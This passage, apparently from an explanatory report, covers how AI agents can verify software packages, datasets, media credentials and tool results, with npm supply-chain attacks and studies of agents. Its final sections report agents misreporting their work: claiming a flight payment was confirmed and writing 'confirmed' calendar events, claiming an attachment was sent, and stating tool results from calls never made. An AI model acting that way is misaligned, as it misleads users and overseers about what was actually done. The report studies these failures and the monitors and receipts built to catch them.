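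Requiring a particular builder would not have helped either. The attestations listed a GitHub-hosted build machine, the repository TanStack/router and the workflow release.yml on the main branch. A receiver who compared these values with those from an earlier, clean release would have found that they all matched, because the malware had used the same pipeline.

Both workflow runs failed, yet packages appeared on npm while they were running. This oddity was outside the attestations, and standard verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published during failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. Outside researchers took about half an hour to detect it. The alert would not work against a more careful attacker, though. TanStack admits it was lucky, because malware that didn't break the tests could have gone unnoticed for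 hours longer.

### Where a comparison could have worked

The malicious packages would have failed a simpler check. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the security advisory for the attack, reports that each package contained a 2.3-megabyte file that was missing from its own list of files. An agent could have downloaded the package without running it, listed the contents and found the extra file. The manifest also named a dependency that doesn't exist on npm. Its address began with TanStack's repository name but led to a commit in the attacker's copy, because GitHub serves commits from every copy of a repository under the original's address.

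An attacker could defeat the first check by adding the file to the list. Rebuilding the package from the commit named in the attestation and comparing it with the one received would be harder to defeat, because the attacker would have had to change TanStack's public source code to make the two match.

Comparing a release with its source could also have exposed part of the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression program that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, became a co-maintainer, and released two versions with a backdoor. Most of the backdoor was in the public repository, disguised as test files. The script that extracted it and built it into the program was only in the release archive, the compressed file that Linux distributions download.

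Someone comparing the archive with the repository could have found that script, but could easily have missed it among many harmless differences. Archives for this kind of software normally include build scripts that developers generate at release time and don't keep in the repository. The disguised test files were the same in both places, and if Jia Tan had also added the script to the repository, there would have been no difference to find. The signatures were valid because Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor while investigating why remote logins had become about half a second slower.

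A comparison can therefore reveal that an attacker has altered one record but not the other. It can't detect malicious code that an authorized person adds to the source, because the source, the package and the provenance will all match.

In June 2026, an attack on Red Hat produced provenance that differed from that of a normal release. BoostSecurity reports that someone with access to a maintainer's GitHub account published more than 30 packages from newly created branches, some of which existed for only about a second. Unit 42 counts at least 32 packages. BoostSecurity infers that npm accepted them because it checked the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch. The attestations were valid and accurately named branches such as "oidc-61fff775". A receiver that accepted only known release branches and tags would have rejected the packages. A rule that allows new tags should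 still require them to look like release tags, such as v2.4.2 after v2.4.1.

### Stolen accounts and abandoned names

The wave of 19 May began with two packages that nobody had updated in over three years. Within half an hour, the malware had spread through the AntV family of data visualization packages and dozens of other packages. VentureBeat reports that 633 malicious versions passed provenance verification, but doesn't name a source for the figure. It attributes the valid certificates to a stolen maintainer account in one place and to stolen workflow tokens in another, either of which would produce a genuine certificate.

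VentureBeat doesn't report which repository the attestations named. A receiver who checked for the expected source would have caught the attack if they named an unrelated repository, but not if they named the package's own. Adventures in Nodeland similarly says that in an attack on Axios, another npm package, provenance would have named exactly the right person. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on another compromised package with valid provenance.

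A flaw in npm's trusted publishing, reported in October 2026, made it possible to take over packages without stealing anything. Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that npm identified each package's approved repository by name rather than by the permanent number GitHub gives it. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, anyone could create a new one under the old name and publish the package from it. Bloom Security, which found the flaw, counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million combined monthly downloads.

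The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the flaw affected only repositories that had never published the package. On 2 October, nearly four months after Bloom's report, GitHub announced that unused configurations would expire after 48 hours. A first successful release now ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say in its statement whether this also covers configurations that had published before the change. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

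A release hijacked in this way would have carried a valid attestation with the repository name that npm expected. A receiver can tell the old repository from the new one if it recorded the old repository's permanent ID number, along with its name, before the takeover.

| Attack or flaw | What the signature or provenance showed | Comparison that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | The right repository, workflow and branch | The package with a clean rebuild |
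| Red Hat | The right repository but a throwaway branch | The branch with the project's release branches |
| npm Trusted Publishing flaw | A repository with the right name but a new owner | The repository's permanent number with the recorded one |
| XZ Utils | An authorized maintainer's signature | The release archive with the public source, for part of the attack |

To estimate how often agents are exposed to such problems, Bloom also analyzed data from dozens of organizations. It found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages, although an exposed package isn't necessarily malicious.

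### Isolated builds, rebuilds and source attestations

Isolated builders would have prevented the TanStack attack, and platforms have started to provide more isolation. In June 2026, GitHub limited how less trusted workflows can change the cache that other workflows use. TanStack has stopped using these caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*.

A company that installs packages can't isolate other people's builds, but it can require a Level 3 builder. Packages with only npm's built-in provenance would fail that requirement. On GitHub, a project reaches Level 3 by using a shared workflow, so its users still have to trust whoever controls that workflow. Isolation also would not have stopped Jia Tan, who didn't need to break into the build.

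Independent rebuilds can expose a compromised build even if the original build platform was badly isolated. A rebuilder builds the package from the same source on separate machines and publishes the result. If the build is reproducible (the same source and tools always produce the same bytes), the digest of the rebuilt package should match that of the original. In TanStack's case, the digests would not have matched. Many builds aren't reproducible, often because they include the build time, so a difference may be harmless. A user can also install the rebuilder's copy without comparing the two, but then has to trust the rebuilder.

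The result of a rebuild also depends on which copy of the source it starts from. Rebuilding XZ Utils from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor, while rebuilding it from the public repository would have produced a clean program. Rebuilding hundreds of packages a month would be impractical for a single agent, but a registry, a Linux distribution or the company's security team could rebuild each package once and publish a signed result for agents to check.

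SLSA also recommends requiring source attestations, which record who changed the code and whether anyone reviewed it. These could have exposed the Red Hat packages, because the attacker had bypassed review. They would not have helped with TanStack, where the release build started from a genuine commit that a maintainer had merged. With XZ Utils, requiring two people to approve each change would have forced Jia Tan to get the disguised test files past another maintainer. That maintainer might well have approved them, since damaged compressed files are a normal way to test a compression program.

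### Waiting and scanning

Waiting a few days before installing a new release takes much less work. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it. A three-day wait would have avoided the TanStack attack, which became public the day it happened. It would also have helped users of Nx Console, a code editor extension. VentureBeat reports that a malicious version was online for less than 40 minutes on 18 May but activated about 6,000 times, mostly through automatic updates.

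The same wait would not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor, which went unnoticed for almost five weeks. A delay also leaves known vulnerabilities open for longer, so Dependabot exempts security updates. An agent needs a similar exemption, but it should depend on a published advisory, because an attacker can call any release a security fix. If everyone waited, some malware might take longer to surface, though this is less of a concern where researchers scan new releases before anyone installs them. GitHub gives no figures on how many attacks its waiting period has prevented.

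Behavioral scanning looks for suspicious features in a package, regardless of who signed it. The two dormant packages in the May 19 wave had several, including a large obfuscated script and dependencies that pointed to raw GitHub commits. npm now combines scanning with optional staged publishing, which holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced that maintainers can approve a staged release only after malware scanning finishes. Staging would probably have stopped the TanStack packages, because the stolen token could publish but could not supply the second factor. BoostSecurity says staging would have stopped the Red Hat attack too, but expects few maintainers to turn it on.

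Attackers adapt to these defenses. npm 12 disables installation scripts by default because malware often uses them to run immediately. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) describes an August attack that worked even with those scripts disabled, because it hid the command in a file that a build tool evaluates. Scanners also have a limitation, which is that most of their flags may be false alarms because malicious releases are rare.

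All these attacks depended on users accepting a new release. The coding agent can therefore avoid most of the risk by staying on pricetable 2.4.1, which the company has already reviewed and pinned, until there is a reason to upgrade. The company can then wait a few days, scan 2.4.2 and compare its files with those of 2.4.1 before changing the pin.

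## Checking datasets and media files against their descriptions

A data file can arrive intact, with a valid signature, and still lack rows or contain prices in the wrong currency. A program can detect many of these errors if the sender describes the contents in enough detail. For the 10,000 price records, a thorough declaration might look like this:

```
file:        prices-2026-w48.json
sha256:      <64 hexadecimal digits>
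records:     10,000
fields:      product (text), supplier (text), price (number above 0),
             currency (three-letter code), date (YYYY-MM-DD)
key:         product + supplier (no pair appears twice)
sources:     <the six suppliers' websites>
collected:   2026-11-23 to 2026-11-29
license:     <the terms on which the suppliers allow reuse>
processing:  copied from product pages; nothing removed or converted
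```

The cleaning agent can check the digest, count, fields and key against the file itself. Checking the last four lines mostly requires outside evidence. For example, *SetGo* (2026) describes a tool that prepares scientific datasets and looks up the declared license in a public registry. The lookup shows that the license exists, but not that the suppliers agreed to it.

### Standards for describing data

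The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard provides a vocabulary for a dataset's history, built on entities, activities and agents. Here the price file is an entity, the collection run is an activity, and the collecting agent is also an agent in PROV's sense. *SetGo* follows this model and records a SHA-256 digest for each file and the inputs and outputs of each activity. If the digest of one step's output differs from the digest of the next step's input, something changed the file in between and nobody recorded it. Matching digests don't show that a step's description is accurate.

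Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers more of what a publisher can declare about a dataset. Version 1.1 of MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), published on 29 January, requires every dataset to declare its name, license, creator, publication date and files. A dataset can also declare the type of each field, the fields that identify a record, and its own history, using the PROV vocabulary. MLCommons' announcement (2026) presents the new version as a way for autonomous systems to interpret and reuse datasets. The ODI, a data research organization, lists Common Crawl, which archives much of the public web, among the new adopters.

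Croissant's properties for a set of records don't include a count, so the collecting agent would have to declare the count separately. Digests are optional. MLCommons strongly recommends them for versioned datasets but advises against them for files that are still changing. If the collecting agent writes one price file a week and never edits it, the file should have a digest. If it updates the file every hour, it should add the digest when the week ends, and until then a checkpoint shouldn't treat the missing digest as a failure.

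The values labeled "sha256" in the specification's opening example are also likely to cause false alarms. They are 32 hexadecimal digits long, but a SHA-256 digest has 64. They probably come from MD5, an older algorithm. A strict checker would reject both files even if nobody had changed them.

The Data and Trust Alliance, a business consortium, wrote a third set of standards, for recording where data came from and how organizations may use it. In March 2025, the standards body OASIS announced a committee to develop them further, with support from Cisco, IBM and Microsoft (OASIS, 2025). The committee produced its first draft specification on 7 May 2026 and took public comments until 12 June, according to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026). The Alliance had settled on eight categories of metadata, according to Bobbit's *How Data Provenance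 Powers Trustworthy AI*.

All three leave the receiver to decide whether the declaration is true and to find a trustworthy source for the expected digest. *Caleta* (2026), a paper on running language models locally, points out that the security of the comparison depends on that source. For the price file, the source is the collecting agent's own record.

### Five checks on the price file

With a declaration like the one above, the cleaning agent can start with the cheapest check and work up:

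| Check | What the agent does | Example of what it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | Computes the file's digest and compares it with the collecting agent's record | Any change since the collecting agent saved the file |
| Count and schema | Counts the records and tests for five fields of the right type | A file with 9,400 records; a price stored as text |
| Ranges and duplicates | Looks for impossible prices, unknown currencies, dates outside the week and repeated products | A page that the collecting agent copied twice |
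| Earlier version | Compares the file with last week's | A supplier whose currency changed from euros to dollars while the amounts stayed the same |
| Sampled records | Compares randomly chosen records with websites or invoices | A wrong price that looks plausible |

The first four checks should take a computer about a second on a file this small. The fifth takes ten hours if a person inspects 300 records at two minutes each, so Deming's comparison of inspection costs with the cost of a defect matters mainly for that check.

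Comparing versions can also expose the 1,200 outdated prices from the supplier that stopped updating its website. They pass the first three checks, but a year of weekly files would show that none of that supplier's prices had changed while other suppliers' prices had. The supplier may have held its prices steady, but the company would know to check that supplier's invoices.

The count is only useful if it comes from the right place. *Proof-Gated Publication* (Khan, 2026) describes a nightly job that copies payments into a table for a finance department. A bug makes the job stop reading one part of the source early, so about 2% of the payments never arrive. The files are well formed, the storage system's checksums match, and a test for a normal number of rows passes because 2% is within the usual variation. The department files a report and discovers the gap weeks later. This incident is a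 composite, but Khan cites a real case in which a data model delivered a few hundred rows instead of more than 80,000.

The collecting agent could make the same mistake by stopping early and counting only the records it saved. The manifest and the file would then both show 9,400 records, and the check would pass. The expected number has to come from somewhere else, such as the product totals on the suppliers' websites.

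Khan proposes comparing the rows themselves as well as their number. A program uses a secret key to turn each row into a large number, then adds the results:

D = H(row 1) + H(row 2) + … + H(row n), modulo 2²⁵⁶

The method calculates a total, D, once for the rows the job should have written and once for the rows in storage. If the totals match, the two sets of rows are almost certainly the same, regardless of order. A missing, duplicated or altered row changes the total. In tests on tables of up to a million rows, the method caught all 8,000 planted faults and blocked no sound data.

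The check can miss lost rows if the list of rows the job should have written comes from the reader that stopped early, because both totals will omit the same 2%. When a step transforms the data, Khan accepts that calculating the expected result independently can roughly double the computing cost.

### What a sample can find

If a person checks 300 random records and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. At that error rate, the chance of a clean sample would be about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. As a rule of thumb, the bound after a clean sample of n records is 3/n. In a dataset of 10,000 prices, a 1% error rate would still mean 100 wrong prices. The calculation also assumes that the person recognizes every error. If they miss one in five, the bound rises to about 1.25%.

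A much smaller sample is enough to find common errors. The outdated prices make up 12% of the file, so 25 random records would include at least one about 96% of the time, though the agent could recognize it only by checking the price against an invoice.

Rare errors are much harder to find by sampling. If an attacker changed only 5 of the 10,000 records, each would have a 97% chance of being left out of a sample of 300, so the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%. A 95% chance would require checking about 4,500 records. A digest obtained through a trusted route would reveal the change with a single read of the file, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had changed the prices on a supplier's website before the collecting agent copied them.

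A sample of the records that arrived can't show which ones are missing. To find those, the person has to pick products from the suppliers' websites and look for them in the file. The sample of records should also be random, since the first 300 may all come from one supplier, and the company should draw it after the file arrives so that the sender can't predict it.

### Harmless changes that break a digest

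A digest also changes when the difference doesn't matter. These two records have the same meaning but different digests:

```
{"product": "hinge", "price": 34}
{"price": 34.0, "product": "hinge"}
```

Line endings cause the same problem. Windows programs often end a line with two characters where other systems use one, so converting a 10,000-line file can add 10,000 bytes without changing any values.

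The usual solution is a canonical form, a single agreed way to write the same data. Gao and Clark (2026), in *Same Data, Different Bytes*, use one for JSON, the text format of the records above. Their program reads each number at its exact decimal value, uses a single encoding for each character that has several, and writes the fields in a fixed order. It checks that no number has changed before computing the digest. It rejects a record that contains the same field name twice, which is sensible because two programs might read different values from it.

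Gao and Clark tested whether this helps agents decide what to do with a dataset that another agent has forwarded. They ran 5,832 trials with six GPT and Claude models. The agents could never see the owner's copy of the data. They could see the owner's published checksum or digest, except in trials where the researchers blocked access to it.

| What the agent received | Correct response | General tools only | With a checksum verifier | With a canonical digest |
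|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same data, written differently | Accept | 18.4% | 28.5% | 98.8% |
| Altered data | Reject, with evidence | 65.9% | 93.8% | 97.4% |
| Data with no reference available | Report that it can't verify | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The low figures in the first row reflect reasonable caution, since an agent that sees a mismatch and can't look at the original has good reason to refuse the file. With the checksum verifier, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the harmless copies but correctly rejected 98.1% of the altered ones. GPT-5.6 Luna was more lenient. With only general tools, it accepted 42.6% of the harmless copies but correctly rejected just 25.0% of the altered ones. The canonical digest helped mainly by letting cautious agents accept sound data.

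The researchers chose the harmless changes themselves, and agents in real pipelines may make others. The rules also have to suit the data. These rules treat 21.5 and 21.500 as equal, although in a laboratory measurement the extra zeros may indicate precision. They also treat a reordered list as different data, so sorting the price records by supplier would still change the digest, even though Khan's total would stay the same.

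Redaction needs another approach because it changes the data itself. Suppose the company removes one supplier's 800 prices before sending the file to an outside contractor. The original and redacted files should not match under any canonical form. The contractor needs a signed record with both files' digests and a description of what the company removed. The data release for *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes an export record that lists exclusions and preserved file digests. The paper warns against using the older internal digests to check public files with different redactions.

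Such a record still requires the contractor to trust the company. If the collecting agent had signed a separate digest for every record in the dataset, the contractor could verify the remaining 9,200 and see that exactly 800 were missing. Each digest should also cover some random data, or the contractor could guess a missing record by trying likely prices until one matched its digest.

Microsoft's *Data Provenance Model for AI Agents* includes a digest of the data and a field for changes such as redaction. But it lists tracking the links between successive records as a planned feature. Without those links, a receiver can learn that someone redacted a file but can't trace it to a particular original.

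### Content Credentials

The main provenance standard for images, video, audio and documents is *Content Credentials*, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose participants include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. It specifies a signed manifest that usually sits inside the file. When a camera takes a photo, it creates a set of assertions, which can include details of the camera and must include a digest of the photo. It then lists the digests of the assertions in a claim and signs the claim. A receiver checks the signature, then the assertions, then the photo.

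The photo's digest is a hard binding, so it no longer matches if anyone changes the bytes it covers. A manifest can also have a soft binding, such as an invisible watermark, that still identifies the picture after someone resizes it. A receiver may be able to use the watermark to find a stored copy of a lost manifest, but the watermark can't show that the picture is unaltered. One manifest can cover a whole folder of training data. Plain text can carry a manifest as invisible characters, but an agent that cleans the text might well delete them.

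When someone edits the photo, the editing program can add a new manifest that refers to the old one. The edit history uses standard terms such as "created", "opened" and "edited". The history can also identify the part of an image, or the paragraphs of a document, that AI changed, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026). It contains only what the editing programs recorded. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a valid signature can't reveal unrecorded events or prove that the scene is real.

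The checks have technical weaknesses too. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues changed the GPS location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. The camera had left the location out of the hard binding, which the standard allows so that people can remove private details later. The researchers also replaced timestamps without being detected.

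Validators can also disagree. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025 after a photographer showed how to use the camera to sign an AI-generated image. Months later, Adobe's tool still reported the image's signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid. Validators can reject legitimate files too. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State passed in January 2025, but the same file failed a year later. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They found that version 2.4, from April 2026, fixed none of the problems they had raised.

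### Whether credentials survive publication

An agent that collects images from the web will rarely find credentials to check. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading files remove them. Re-encoding means saving the content again in another format, size or quality, as many websites do automatically to make pages load faster.

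On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 images and videos from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded them again (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Fifteen of the files had carried machine-readable signals of their origin before the upload. Most of these signals were missing from the downloaded copies, except for those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added new credentials for its own AI labels.

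The platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%) as AI-generated, ranging from 7 of 17 on X to 14 of 17 on Instagram. A label shows that the platform recognized the file as AI-made, but a receiver with only the downloaded copy may have nothing to verify.

Platforms also miss signals because they read different metadata. In March 2026, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted more than 200 AI-generated files on five platforms. The best two labeled 67% of them, and Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, concluded that Instagram seemed to read an older metadata field but not C2PA, while LinkedIn did the reverse. An agent's validator could also miss signals if it reads only one type of metadata.

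Credentials are rare on news sites too. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) examined 7,350 photos from 477 publishers on 1 November and found C2PA manifests in 0.54% of them. Only 9.9% had any of the older IPTC metadata. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) explains that the survey can't easily distinguish photos that lost their metadata from those that never had any.

Some of the few manifests that survive fail validation. In July, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reported 15 manifests, four of them on IPTC's own website, among 6,845 images. Thirteen were valid, and the two failures could easily be false alarms. One had an expired certificate, and the other no longer matched its image, which IPTC says typically happens when a delivery network re-encodes the file.

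A missing credential is therefore almost no evidence that a photo is fake. Suppose that 10% of the photos an agent finds are fake, that fakes never have credentials, and that 0.54% of genuine photos do. A photo without credentials then has about a 10.05% chance of being fake, up from 10%.

A missing credential means more when the agent has reason to expect one. If a supplier sends its product photos directly and has signed every one for a year, an unsigned photo is a mismatch, and the agent should ask the supplier about it before using it.

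## Checking tool results and reports from other agents

A tool result is whatever a search, program, database or other agent returns when an agent calls it. A file usually arrives with something to compare it with, such as a digest or a record count, but often nobody can declare a tool result's contents in advance, because the agent made the call to find them out. A report from another agent, such as "the booking is confirmed" or "all tests passed", is itself a declaration, but it arrives without the booking or the tests it describes.

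Such a report can be false for three reasons. Suppose the coding agent tells the deploying agent that all tests passed:

- The tool returned something wrong. The test program crashed after 10 of 200 tests and still reported success.
- The agent misreported the result. Two tests failed, and the agent wrote that all of them passed.
- The agent made no call. It never ran the tests.

The deploying agent can't tell from the coding agent's report alone whether the tests never ran, the coding agent misreported the results, or the test program is faulty. A record of the coding agent's calls would show whether the tests ran, and comparing the report with the test program's output would expose misreporting. Detecting a faulty test program requires evidence from elsewhere, such as a second run on another machine.

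### A booking that nobody confirmed

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Korean and Singaporean AI Safety Institutes, tested three models on 12 routine tasks. In one run of a flight-booking task, the agent clicked the "Pay" button, and the browser tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent waited without taking one, then wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment. The next snapshot still showed the payment form.

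The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and wrote that it could see the reservation details. It then created two events in a real Google Calendar, with a reservation number, flight numbers and the status "confirmed", and told the user the booking was complete. Any agent that later reads the calendar will find two well-formed events and no sign of a problem. One snapshot before creating the events would have shown that the booking was unconfirmed.

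In another run, an agent told a new employee by email that the company handbook was attached. The call that sent the email had no attachment, and the agent had noted two steps earlier that it couldn't attach the file. A language model grading the run caught the false claim by comparing the email's text with the call. Baek and colleagues don't estimate how often agents make such claims.

### Results from calls that never happened

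*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agent reported a tool's result without having run any tool. The true rates are probably higher, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged.

The harness caused much of the problem. When a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same message, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the tool. This explains 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model made no tool call. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with this harness but in 93.5% with the model's own tool-calling interface. A company that sees invented results should first make sure its harness rejects any final answer that comes with an unexecuted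 tool request.

A tool can also return a correct result for a call that contains a wrong value. Gurram changed one detail in the agent's first call to a valid but wrong value, such as requesting a forecast for Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers was 52.4% without the change and 74.5% with it. It was rare for the agents to notice the error and repeat the call correctly. A receipt for the Manchester forecast would be genuine, so the harness also has to compare the details of each call with the original request.

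### When a wrong result is worse than none

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, gave agents the same questions with the same prompt, changing only whether the tool returned correct information, misleading information or no information. The F1 scores below measure how closely the words in an answer match those in the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| Model and task | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
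|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-step questions (F1) | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, multi-step questions (F1) | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fact checking (% correct) | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic with a calculator (% correct) | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

GPT-4o could answer many of the questions from memory, but it lost almost all of that ability when every search returned the wrong text, which is a severe test. It used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, so some of its failures may come from running out of steps rather than from relying on the wrong text. When only the first search was wrong, Qwen2.5-7B's score recovered to 39.1.

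Warning the agents that tools may be unreliable raised their scores by only 1.4 to 5.7 points. Zhang and colleagues also tried running each search twice and discarding results that disagreed. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by up to 5.9 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by up to 4.8. With Qwen, the check never accepted a misleading result, but real faults may be harder to catch. The simulation drew the two results independently, so two wrong ones rarely matched, whereas a database with an outdated price will return it both times. The check also discarded many sound results.

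After the agent discarded a result, it had to rely on its memory. When 70% of results were misleading, the check raised Qwen's score by 50 points on questions the model could answer without searching and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. A model has no useful memory of last week's supplier prices, so an agent that rejects a price should report it as unavailable.

### Incomplete data that looks complete

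Agents cope better with an obvious failure than with a partial one. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made a tool fail in a particular way during each run. Across 2,100 runs, the agents answered correctly in 45.6%, gave no answer or admitted they had none in 37.1%, and stated a wrong answer as fact in 17.3%.

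Runs ended in a false answer 15.3% of the time when a tool denied permission to read something, and 38.3% of the time when it returned only part of the data and no error. In one run, the agent received half the rows in a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. "Fabricate" is a strong word for that case, since the agent correctly added up the rows it had.

Kaynar and colleagues use "silent ingestion" to describe an agent accepting faulty data at first contact and building an answer on it. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned incomplete or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once. To isolate the effect of the content, they changed only what the tool returned. Incomplete data led to false answers in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% when the tool returned an explicit refusal. A more capable agent didn't solve the problem. DeepSeek-V4 gave the fewest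 false answers overall, at 5.5%, but the rate was 27.2% in runs with incomplete data.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper difference with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every tool call in the test returned an unusable result. When the tool labeled the result an error, the model never answered dishonestly under a typical company prompt. When the tool labeled it "ok" but returned "[REDACTED]" instead of the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest, meaning that the model stated a value it didn't have or gave a false reason for not having one.

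Requiring the model to begin its answer with "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87% across all types of failure. Sethi and colleagues found no instructions for failed tools in the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks, so adding this requirement is an easy improvement. But the test contained no usable tool results, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly, and the test doesn't measure how often the requirement makes an agent reject good data.

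They also suggest making silent failures explicit before the model sees them. A harness could check that the requested field exists and has the right form, and return an error if it doesn't.

### A monitor for final answers

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that checks an agent's final answer in up to four ways:

1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and objects if none of them appears.
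2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
3. If the answer is a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows that the tools returned.
4. For the remaining answers, a language model checks whether the agent answered the question it was asked.

The agent can revise its answer once after an objection, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily ruin a correct answer. An earlier version just asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, and it flagged 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

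The final monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut false ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the improvement probably came from its model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was stronger than any of the agents and also advised them during the run after an error appeared.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Partial data usually produced no error to trigger the monitor, and a total calculated from half the rows is consistent with those rows. As with the price file, a separate count would reveal the missing rows. The harness can get this count by querying the database for the number of matching rows before fetching them.

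Simpler monitors can do more harm than good. Gurram tested one that refused to answer after repeated tool errors, or if the answer contained a number missing from the tool results. It took about seven microseconds per run, but it wrongly flagged list numbers and parts of dates as invented values. With GPT-4o-mini, it refused 186 tasks. The model got 100 of those wrong when run without the monitor, fewer than the 130 expected from refusing tasks at random.

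### Receipts for tool calls

A receipt is a record of one tool call that the harness writes and the model cannot forge. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a receipt that contains the tool's name, digests of its input and output, the number of results, important facts such as names and prices, and the time. The harness adds a cryptographic code that requires a secret key the model never sees.

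The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's ID, and cites that ID for each claim it makes. A program then checks each claim against the cited receipt. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the model misreported the result. If the receipt doesn't exist, the call never happened. A claim that the search found nothing needs a receipt with a count of zero. The model also has to label its inferences, so that "Alice seems worried" isn't mistaken for something an email stated.

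Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated responses, two-thirds of them with planted errors. It caught 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the sound responses, and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. It detected 94.2% of invented calls and 87.6% of wrong counts. Looking up an ID should expose every invented call, so the misses probably occurred earlier, when the program was working out what the agent claimed. Real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

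In the sample receipt, the cryptographic code doesn't cover the number of results or the important facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate it. A builder should make the code cover every field. The design also uses the same key to write and check receipts, which works inside one company but not between companies, because anyone who can check a receipt can forge one.

### Other ways to check a claim

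Receipts cover only the calls that a company's own harness makes. For an outside agent's report, or a claim about the state of the world, the receiver needs other evidence. Most of these checks can run in ordinary code:

| Check | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Match the claim to a receipt | The receipt shows that 200 tests ran on the current version and none failed | A fault in the tests |
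| Replay the calculation | Recalculate the average price rise from the cleaned records | Errors in the records |
| Query the resulting state | Ask the released program for its version number | A change after the query |
| Consult a second source | Compare a website price with an invoice | An error in both sources |
| Check ranges and units | Reject a negative price or an amount with no currency | A wrong value that looks plausible |

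The best way to check an action is usually to query the resulting state. The booking agent should have opened its list of reservations before creating the calendar events. Clicking "Pay" again would have been a bad check, since it might have charged the user twice.

Range checks are fast but miss many errors. The faulty calculator in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues was typically off by about 10%, which few range checks would catch, but redoing the sum with another program would have exposed the error immediately. Fetching a cited web page again is slower, adding 200 to 500 milliseconds in Basu's system, which caught 78.4% of invented sources. It can also fail because the page has changed or blocks the request.

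### Pramana and evidence-carrying termination

Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a standard format for claims, named after a term in classical Indian philosophy for the means of acquiring knowledge. It divides claims into four types according to what supports them:

- A measurement comes from a record, so the verifier fetches the record and compares the value.
- An inference follows from other claims, so the verifier replays the reasoning.
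- An analogy rests on a similar case, so the verifier recalculates the similarity.
- A citation relies on a source, so the verifier fetches the source and looks for the quoted passage.

The result is "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable", which separates claims that nobody could check from claims that failed. An MCP tool result can include the format as extra data, and programs that don't recognize it can ignore it.

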